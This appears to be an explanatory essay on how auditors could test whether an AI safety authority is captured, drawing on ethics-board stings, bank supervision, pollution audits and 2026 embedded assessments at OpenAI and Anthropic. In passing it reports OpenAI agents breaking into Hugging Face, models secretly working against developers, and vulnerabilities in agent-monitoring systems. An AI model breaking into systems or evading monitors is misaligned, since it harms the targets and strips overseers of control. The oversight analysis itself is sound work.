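- Did the delegates see your original wording?
- Have you raised an objection that you believe never reached them?
- Have you left something out because of how a manager or the laboratory might react?

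An outside auditor could then compare the analyst's draft with the version the delegates received. The last question has no document to check against, but it's the only one that would reveal whether an analyst softens her own report before anyone tells her to.

### The list experiment

Staff might be more honest if nobody could tell how any one of them had answered. A list experiment is designed to achieve this by hiding the sensitive question among harmless ones.

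The investigator randomly divides the 60 staff into two groups of 30. People in one group read three harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than two years", and report only how many are true for them. The other group does the same with those three statements plus a fourth: "A manager has softened one of my findings without new evidence." An analyst in the second group who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether the fourth statement is one of them.

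Because the investigator assigned the groups at random, they should be similar on the harmless statements. Any difference between their averages should therefore come from the fourth. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.8, the estimate is

1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3

or 30% of the staff. This assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others.

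Unfortunately, two groups of 30 can easily differ by that much by luck. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8²/30 + 0.8²/30) ≈ 0.21

and the 95% interval runs from about −10% to 70%. Since a negative share is impossible, the result is compatible with anything from no softened findings at all to seven analysts in ten.

The investigator can't reduce the margin of error by asking more people, because the 60 are the whole staff. She would need about 490 people in each group to get within ten percentage points. The 997 scientists who answered the first FDA survey would have been just enough. Repeating the experiment every year for five years might bring the margin down to about 18 points, but that would give her a five-year average, and she wants to know what is happening now.

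In a small staff, colleagues may also know which of the harmless statements apply to an analyst, and could then work out her answer to the fourth from her total. If all four are true for her, her answer of "four" reveals that to anyone who sees it. For a staff of 60, confidential interviews with an outside auditor would be more informative, provided that staff believed they could talk to the auditor safely.

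### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, three people who had worked on safety at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, announced that the company had dismissed them the week before. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they examined the company's records of the break-in.

Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to those contacts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that he was told on his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing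 in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

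OpenAI denied retaliating. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. They said it had also uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told the broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It gave no details, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

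The two accounts could both be partly true. Korbak could have broken a written rule that everybody had ignored during a hectic investigation, and OpenAI could have enforced it against him because his warnings had become tiresome. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, so someone independent would have to read the investigation file and check whether other employees who shared similar material kept their jobs.

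The remaining employees' beliefs are what matter for a later survey. In their open letter, the three wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and no longer knew what they were allowed to do with outside experts. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said some feared the company would search their personal phones. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, but at least some employees have very likely become more careful. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with evaluators, and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, can't be sure that her own contacts are safe.

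Suppose the same thing happened at the joint laboratory's authority, and that staff who haven't had a finding softened always say so. The table gives three possible surveys.

| Situation | Staff with a softened finding | Share of them who admit it | Reports in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissals | 20 | 80% | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Afterwards, if staff are afraid and nothing else changes | 20 | 40% | 8 of 60 (13%) |
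| Afterwards, if staff are not afraid and managers interfere less | 10 | 80% | 8 of 60 (13%) |

An outsider would see reports of interference halve but couldn't tell whether the authority had reformed or staff had become afraid to report it. This would be true even if the dismissals were justified, because an employee who doesn't know the reasons may be just as frightened by a fair dismissal as by an unfair one. The survey could also overstate interference if angry colleagues of the three exaggerated their complaints.

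Good survey results are weak evidence for some time after a disputed dismissal. A specific report of interference is stronger evidence than it would have been before the dismissal, because the person making it took a greater risk, but an auditor should still check it against the drafts.

Management can reduce the damage by telling staff in writing what they may share, with whom, and who can approve an exception. A channel that doesn't run through management would also help. OpenAI's later programme for embedded assessors only partly provides one. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, at least one assessor must involve the company before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved.

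The joint laboratory's auditors could also interview everyone who leaves the authority, whether they resigned, retired or lost their jobs. People who have left no longer depend on their managers for promotion, although they may still need a reference. Some will be bitter, so the auditors should ask each of them for the title of a report that changed and roughly when it changed.

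## Comparing the authority with a second judgement

An auditor who interviews departing staff may learn that somebody softened a report, but she still won't know whether the authority should have refused the model. To judge that, she needs a second opinion on the same evidence.

A second judgement identifies, at least provisionally, which proposals were unsafe, which a record of approvals can't do alone. Suppose a panel of outsiders reads the files behind the joint laboratory's 24 approvals and would have refused five. Measured against the panel, the authority's discrimination is the share of safe proposals it approved minus the share of unsafe ones it approved. It approved all 19 that the panel considered safe and all five that the panel considered unsafe, so its discrimination is 1 − 1 = 0. If it had refused four of the five, the figure would have been 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

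The panel might be wrong. Investigators in other fields have dealt with this by planting a case whose defects they already knew, having two supervisors alternate at the same institution, or remeasuring what the first reviewer claimed to have measured.

### The ethics boards and the invented device

In the United States, an ethics board has to approve a trial of an experimental drug or medical device before the trial begins. Some of these boards are companies that charge researchers for the review. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested three of these companies with a made-up trial.

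*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how the investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a false CV and a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several that the FDA gives as examples of "significant risk". The investigators kept parts of the study plan vague and falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. They picked boards that required relatively little paperwork, so the three boards don't represent the whole industry.

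Two boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and an employee there later called the plan "junk". A member of the other board said the plan was the riskiest thing he had seen on that board. The third, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, approved the trial by seven votes to none, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Coast had accepted the false claim of FDA clearance as a reason to skip a risk assessment, though a quick search of the FDA's public database would have shown no record of it.

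Coast did ask for one change, a rewrite of the consent form so that a ten-year-old could read it. If the modification rate had included small changes, this would have counted in Coast's favour.

*An Overseer of Trials in Medicine Draws Fire* (Meier, 2009) reports data from the congressional hearing showing that Coast had reviewed 356 proposals in five years and rejected one. Coast could have explained this high approval rate as the surveillance court's defenders did, by saying that researchers fixed or dropped bad proposals before they could be rejected. That explanation was harder to apply to the planted proposal, because the investigators knew it was bad and two competitors had recognised this from similar documents.

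If a careful board approves one such proposal in ten and a lax board approves eight in ten, a single approval is eight times as probable from the lax board. That is strong evidence of laxity to get from one decision, but it can't show how often Coast approved dangerous trials.

Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, objected that the government had committed fraud. According to the company's press release, which Applied Clinical Trials published as *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), when Coast asked for proof that the researcher had a licence, the GAO forged one, in violation of Virginia law. Coast said the GAO had also supplied false credentials and a fake FDA number.

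Dueber had a point about the credentials. None of the three boards questioned the licence or the CV, so the forgery would have fooled Coast's stricter competitors too. But those competitors could see that the plan lacked evidence of safety without detecting the forgery. The GAO had tested two skills at once, spotting a liar and judging a study. Anyone who plants a case at a safety authority should decide which skill to test, because an honest and competent reviewer could fail to spot a liar.

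It is harder to say whether Coast was captured or careless. Its customers paid for its reviews, it advertised its speed, and its revenue had more than doubled since 2004, to $9.3 million. The FDA had also found that Coast let an unqualified person approve another study's recruitment advertisement after its qualified reviewers had found it unacceptable. Approving it anyway looks more like pleasing a customer than like carelessness.

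However, the invented company was unknown to Coast and had no influence over it. After the test, the FDA cited Coast for five violations, which Koustas (2009) lists in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*. They include failures to assess the risks to patients and to check the consent form. A careless board would have made the same mistakes. The GAO could have learnt more by sending equally bad proposals from an unknown company and from one of Coast's largest customers. If Coast had approved only the second, capture would have been a better explanation than carelessness. Even this comparison would have missed a board that was lenient to everyone who paid.

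Coast said that it had spent over $100,000 defending itself and laid off at least five people. It then agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, lost important customers, and decided to close. Koustas estimated that the closure could affect about 300 ongoing studies. An investigator who plants a case at a safety authority should therefore settle beforehand what will happen if the authority fails, since the country may have no other.

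### Bank supervisors who take turns

Rotation avoids the deception that a planted case requires. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, at intervals set by law. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. A bank can't choose which supervisor comes next, and most banks change only gradually between examinations. If ratings regularly get worse when the federal supervisor arrives and better when the state supervisor returns, the supervisors are the likely cause.

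Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, although both applied the same rules. State supervisors partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. Under federal supervision, the same banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and more capital relative to their risks.

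Rotation can show that two reviewers differ, but not which is right, since the federal supervisors could have been too harsh. The researchers looked at what happened to the banks later. In states where supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid. This suggests that the leniency did harm, though states differ in other ways that could affect how their banks do.

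State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and to some extent they had fewer resources. The researchers found no support for the suspicion that they wanted jobs at the banks. If a supervisor downgrades a local bank in a recession, her neighbours may lose their loans, so she can favour the bank even if nobody there tries to influence her.

The joint laboratory could imitate this by setting up two panels that take alternate proposals. Somebody would have to fix the order in advance, or the director would save her difficult proposals for the friendlier panel. But the method needs far more decisions than the laboratory makes. If one panel refused 10% of proposals and the other 20%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 400 decisions, which would take 33 years at 12 a year. Giving both panels the same proposals would be quicker, because differences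 between proposals would no longer affect the comparison.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

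They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, in which auditors were given plants by lot and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings were accurate also earned more. The other plants kept the old system, and engineers measured their pollution too.

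Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was over the limit, the auditors passed 52 of every 59 violators (88%), so their discrimination was at most about 0.12. The auditors' reports alone could not have shown this, because they recorded most of the violators as compliant.

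The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest under the new one. This helps answer the question the GAO's test left open. Changing who pays an auditor doesn't teach him to use his instruments, so incompetence can't explain the difference. However, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements and the bonus, because the plants got them all together.

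The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody can measure the safety of a frontier model the way an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe. A second reviewer could repeat a particular test, such as one of whether a monitoring system catches sabotage, and check whether the laboratory reported the result honestly. She would still have to judge whether the result was good enough.

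### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, nobody outside an AI company could have repeated most of its internal tests, because outside evaluators usually got a model through the same kind of interface as a customer. That began to change in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

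METR did at least three more pieces of work inside the two companies that year:

| Subject | People and time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents | three people, six days on site | they could not query the model involved |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | two people, three weeks | they could publish only a broad summary |
| How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | a small team, 11 weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

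A second judgement is of little use if the second judge has too little time to review the evidence. The investigators of the break-in had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

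The review of OpenAI's monitoring system produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a summary for the public. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell whether something important was missing.

METR had better terms at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a great deal, but METR could report that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing evidence. That matters because the result was open to argument. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the figure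 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Another analyst might reasonably have disagreed with METR but couldn't have seen most of the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to speed up, increasing the danger that worried METR (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, but it would justify showing the evidence to a third party under the same restrictions as well as withholding it from the public.

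As part of the same work, METR read the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This comes closer than the other work to the kind of second judgement that could test a safety authority, because METR applied the company's own threshold to non-public evidence. But METR was responding to Anthropic's argument, so it didn't reach its verdict blind. It also published in November, nearly four months after the date its verdict describes, which was too late to affect any decision made that summer.

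Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, want much stronger arrangements. Under their proposals, assessors would work inside the company continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work. The company would have to give reasons for refusing them anything. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove findings just because it disliked them. Serious concerns would go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

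That last step would improve the committee's decisions but make the committee harder to test. Once the members have read an assessor's warning, nobody can find out what they would have decided without it. A laboratory could improve the decisions and still test the committee by having the members record a provisional verdict before they read the assessor's report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table gives OpenAI's description of the agreements, taken from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and the limits that Mother Jones reported.

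| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, the monitoring system | narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
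| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has published the most detail. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

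OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a clear improvement on the terms METR and Redwood had in the summer.

The rule on what employees tell the assessors is more unusual. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. This protects OpenAI against rumours, since the engineer may have misunderstood what happened. But if the logs are outside the agreed scope, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about the monitor. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to attest, and repeated refusals would be informative.

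Critics focused on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but concluded that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise.

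OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved. The answer is fair for a first attempt, but having to ask OpenAI for permission is a poor substitute for a right of access, particularly after the October dismissals, because an employee might not want her employer to know that an assessor had asked for her by name.

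The four assessors will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards, but even better access to models and staff would not let them test the Safety and Security Committee. To measure how well the committee discriminates between safe and unsafe models, somebody would also have to see what it decided about the same models and what evidence it had at the time. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Comparing the findings with the committee's decisions would be one way to check that influence.

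### Who pays the assessors

Auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a system in which the plants no longer chose or paid them. Independence is more complicated for assessors of AI companies, because even those funded by donations may depend indirectly on the industry.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced connections among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how the public would react if a charity that took money from investors in BP and Shell paid for those companies' environmental inspections.

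Bak-Coleman's evidence shows connections but doesn't show that they altered any findings. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence that it doesn't just say what the industry wants. Donors could also push assessors toward alarming findings, because a charity that worries about human extinction may prefer to fund people who produce them. But Bak-Coleman's main point still holds. He argues that what matters is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessors, and an outsider who knows that the assessor used to work for the company has some reason not to.

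Goodfire's position is awkward for a different reason. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers, but outsiders should give less weight to praise of OpenAI from a firm it recently tried to buy.

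Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. (Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, and would have to live with these rules.)

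The system in Gujarat suggests one such way. Every frontier developer could pay into a fund run by an independent body, which could choose an assessor by lot from those with the right skills. Because so few organisations are qualified, the body might often draw one with a conflict of interest. It would then need to exclude that organisation and draw again, and for some specialised work there might be no eligible assessors left.

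### A protocol for the joint laboratory

The joint laboratory's founding agreement could authorise auditors to test the authority in two ways. The auditors would choose half of the real proposals at random, and a second panel would judge the same files without knowing the authority's verdicts. The auditors would also plant defects in four files a year.

Outsiders couldn't test the authority with an invented frontier model, because the delegates know which models the laboratory is training. They could instead alter a real submission, for example by changing a table to show that the monitoring system missed half of all attacks while the summary still called it effective. An auditor would keep the true file under seal and reveal the alteration after the delegates voted. The authority would then start again with the correct file, and no decision on an altered file could take effect. A few people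 on the laboratory's team would have to know about the test, since the authority's staff would ask them questions. The founding agreement would also have to permit the deception, so that nobody could call it forgery.

The GAO's test couldn't separate capture from carelessness, so the auditors should plant half the defects in projects that the director or a powerful state badly wants, and half in projects that nobody much cares about. After two years there would be four defects in each group. Suppose a careful authority approves 15% of all planted defects and a careless one approves 70%. A captured authority approves 70% in the projects its sponsors want and 15% in the rest. The table shows the probability of three possible results.

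| Planted defects approved | If careful | If careless | If captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 4 in wanted projects, 1 of 4 in others | 19% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 in wanted projects, none of 4 in others | 0.6% | 0.3% | 21% |
| 3 of 4 in wanted projects, 3 of 4 in others | 0.01% | 17% | 0.5% |

A captured authority is about 36 times as likely as a careful one to produce the result in the middle row. For the 24 approvals, that ratio was at most 9.8, and they could not rule out carelessness at all. Eight planted defects can therefore provide stronger evidence than two years of ordinary decisions.

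This works only if the effect of capture is large. If a sponsor's wishes raised the chance of a bad approval from 15% to 30%, the auditors would need about 240 planted defects to detect the increase reliably, which would take them 60 years.

The second panel would help show whether the authority's real approvals were sound, which planted defects can't do. The auditors would draw the sample before the model launched but after each vote, so that nobody could prepare those files with special care. They would give the panel the same file the delegates had, with the sponsor's name and the planned launch date removed. If the panel and the authority disagreed, a third reviewer would read both sets of reasons without knowing whose they were.

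The panel should also review the files with planted defects. If it misses as many defects as the authority does, its disagreements with the authority on real proposals are weak evidence that the authority judged them wrongly.

Twelve blind reviews in two years would still leave wide uncertainty. Even if the panel agreed with every approval it reviewed, it might still refuse as many as 22% of the authority's approvals in the long run. A few serious disagreements would be more useful than the rate of disagreement, because auditors could study what the authority had overlooked in each case.

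The auditors should write down the rules before the first test:

- how many files they will sample and alter, and how they will draw them
- which part of the safety standard each planted defect breaches, with confirmation from two outside experts that it would justify a refusal
- what counts as catching a defect, including a correction that staff demand before the vote
- who learns the results, and when the public gets the totals
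- what follows one missed defect, and what follows several

Without the second rule, an authority that failed would call the defect trivial or unfair, and the public couldn't judge whether it was. In the GAO's test, the two boards that refused the trial provided a check on that claim, though nobody could have known in advance that they would.

Cost is a serious objection. The authority has 60 staff and makes 12 decisions a year, so each decision takes about five person-years. Repeating that work for six proposals a year would require 30 more people. A panel of five who only read the files would be much cheaper, but it would rely on the laboratory's measurements, including any mistakes in them. As a compromise, the panel could pick one important test from each file and have outside engineers run it again, as the researchers did with the chimneys in Gujarat.

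Secrecy is easier to manage than the laboratory will probably claim. METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises, with an escort and on devices that never left the building, and the panel could do the same. The totals contain no secrets, since a statement that the authority caught six of eight planted defects wouldn't help anyone build or attack a model.

The panel's most dangerous fault would be to share the authority's bias. Suppose the authority and the panel each approve 40% of unsafe proposals. If their mistakes are independent, the panel will refuse 60% of the unsafe proposals that the authority approved. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, it will refuse only 30%, and if they always make the same mistakes, it will refuse none. Outsiders would then see perfect agreement and trust the authority more.

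Planted defects reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the auditors can plant only the kinds of defect they have thought of. If the auditors, the panel and the authority's staff all trained at the same few laboratories, they may all overlook the same danger. The panel should therefore include people from outside that circle, such as an aircraft certifier or a tester from a country that doesn't fund the laboratory. They would need help with the technical material, but they would be more likely to ask why everyone else considers a particular risk too small to test.

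## Combining the indicators when the authority knows it is watched

Suppose an investigator at the joint laboratory has four results: 24 approvals without a refusal, 24 unanimous votes, a cluster of approvals just before launch dates, and a planted defect that the authority missed. Each has an innocent explanation, so she wants to know how strongly they suggest capture when taken together.

### Multiplying the ratios

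The standard method is Bayes' rule. The investigator starts with the odds of capture before she looks at the evidence, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each indicator:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × LR₄

If she first puts the chance of capture at 20%, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose the ratios are 1.3 for the approvals, 2 for the lack of dissent, 1.5 for the timing and 3 for the missed defect. Their product is 11.7, which raises the odds to about 2.9 and the chance of capture to about 75%.

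These ratios are illustrative, and no one has measured them for an AI safety authority. Daniel Carpenter complained in ProMarket that there are no agreed measurements or warning signs for identifying capture, even at ordinary regulators.

Multiplying is correct only if the indicators are independent, meaning that once we know whether the authority is captured, one indicator gives no further clue about another. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls independence a "strong assumption" when doctors run one test after another, and it is probably false here. Early consultation makes refusals rare, leaves delegates little to disagree about and helps votes take place on schedule, so this one harmless habit could produce the first three indicators.

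A patient with an inflamed knee may have pain, swelling and redness. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, which describes a diagnostic program, uses this example to show why overlapping symptoms can distort a diagnosis. The program therefore has to work out how much each new finding adds to those it has already counted.

The investigator should do the same. Suppose 80% of captured authorities vote unanimously and 40% of independent ones do, which gives the ratio of 2. Among authorities that never refuse anything, the figures might be 90% and 60%, because early consultation makes unanimity common even where nobody is captured. Once she has counted the approvals, unanimity contributes a ratio of only 90/60, or 1.5. Together the two indicators give 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95, whereas multiplying their separate ratios would have given 1.3 × 2 = 2.6.

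The investigator will rarely know those figures, but she can use a cautious shortcut. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report tests for adulterated honey, suggests that if two results are strongly correlated, the analyst should count only one and may choose the larger. If early consultation explains the first three indicators, the investigator would keep the factor of 2 for dissent and drop the other two indicators. Multiplying by 3 for the missed defect gives 6, which makes the chance of capture 60%.

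Without the missed defect, the cautious estimate would be only 33%. The investigator should therefore spend her time on evidence that early consultation can't explain, since a fourth indicator of the same kind as the first three would add little.

She must also count evidence in the authority's favour, because if she collects only suspicious facts, she will eventually conclude that any authority is captured. If the authority had refused a model that the director badly wanted, the ratio for that refusal might be 0.2, which would lower the 60% to 23%.

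The calculation has also left out carelessness. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that the authority is captured, 20% that it is careless and 60% that it is careful. A careless authority might produce unanimous votes and miss planted defects just as often as a captured one. The same evidence would then leave a 40% chance of capture, 40% of carelessness and 20% of careful review. She could be fairly confident that something was wrong, but she couldn't tell whether it was capture or carelessness.

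### Campbell's law

The authority may change its behaviour once it knows which indicators the investigator uses. The psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem, now called Campbell's law, in the 1970s. He wrote that the more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt that indicator, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

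The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, is a well-documented example. Every October it published how many enforcement actions it had brought, and it cited these figures when asking Congress for money. The count rose 50%, from 503 in 2000 to a record 755 in 2014. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) examined 15 years of these actions and found that the SEC's core enforcement had not grown since 2002.

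Much of the growth came from counting the same misconduct more than once. In 2013, for example, the SEC sued a lawyer for defrauding his customers, then brought one action to bar him from the industry and another to stop him practising before the SEC. It counted all three. Such second and third proceedings rose from 23% to 34% of the total over the period.

The SEC also brought more easy cases. Actions against companies that had failed to file their reports rose from 2% of the total in 2003 to 20% in 2013. Most of these companies were empty shells that didn't respond, and the SEC didn't have to prove that anyone had meant to do wrong. In September 2014, the last month of its financial year, it brought 36 similarly easy-to-prove actions over insiders' failure to report their share trades.

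Meanwhile, some of the harder work declined. Velikonja found that new cases against brokers fell between 2010 and 2014, although the published figures made the SEC look tougher on brokers, with an average of 121 actions a year in that period, up from 89 in the previous decade.

This doesn't prove that the SEC chose its cases to improve its statistics. Fraudsters often use the shares of defunct companies, so removing those shares from the market protects investors. The SEC's enforcement director said the agency disagreed with several of the study's observations, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015). Still, about a month after a draft of the study circulated, the SEC began to report the repeat proceedings separately. The GAO later found that the SEC's enforcement division still had no written procedures for producing its public reports.

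Velikonja recommends that somebody outside an agency choose its performance measures. At the joint laboratory, the auditors should therefore define what counts as a halt, and the authority should have no say in the definition.

Publishing a target can do good even if people game it. From 2002, the English government gave ambulance services public star ratings that depended heavily on whether they reached 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three services met the target in the year to March 2001 and 26 out of 31 did four years later. But while the ratings were in use, inspectors found that around a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times.

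The inspectors caught them by comparing the number of calls on either side of the eight-minute limit. Accurately recorded times should tail off smoothly, so the inspectors used the number of responses between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine. Where far fewer calls than predicted took just over eight minutes, somebody had probably changed the missing calls' times to bring them under the limit. Yet the inspectors estimated that these corrections had improved a service's results by at most 6%, while actual performance had improved by up to 20%. In Wales and Scotland, which had the same target but no star ratings, the share of calls that met the limit stayed below 60%.

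The joint laboratory's auditors should therefore publish the indicators rather than keep them all secret for fear of gaming. They should expect the authority to aim for them.

### What a captured authority could stage

Suppose that in any year an independent authority has a 40% chance of halting at least one project, and a captured one has a 5% chance. A halt is then strong evidence of independence. If the captured authority starts staging halts and also reaches 40%, a halt no longer helps outsiders tell the two apart. If it reaches 80%, a halt becomes evidence of capture. An indicator's usefulness therefore depends on how much a captured authority would have to give up to fake it.

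An authority can halt an unimportant project and show parliament the refusal, while a small team without a powerful sponsor loses only a few weeks. The auditors could record each project's budget and main supporters before the authority decides. An authority that halts three of 12 projects in a year has a halt rate of 25%, but parliament should give that rate little weight if the three projects use only 2% of the laboratory's computing budget. The auditors should also check whether any halted project restarted under another name.

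Token dissent is even easier to arrange, because the proposal still passes. The delegates could take turns so that nobody looks like a troublemaker, but this would leave a pattern. If each delegate were equally likely to dissent each time, the probability that seven lone dissents would come from seven different delegates would be about 0.6%. An honest authority might also appoint a different delegate each time to argue against approval, but it could announce that it does so. The sealed judgements that delegates write before a discussion would show whether the dissenter had any doubts before it was her turn.

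An analyst can lengthen the authority's written reasons in a few days, and a language model can do it in a few minutes, so auditors should give no credit for length. They could instead list every result that the authority has said would make it refuse approval, and check its later decisions against the list. Reasons that add nothing to the list should not count, however long they are. A captured authority would have more to lose by stating definite standards than by writing at length, because the standards limit what it can approve later.

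The authority could spread approvals away from deadlines by voting earlier, which would save the laboratory time and make the review even shorter. The director could also announce a later launch date than she intends to keep. To detect these tactics, the auditors would need the date in her internal plans, the hours that staff worked on the file, and the time each delegate first opened it.

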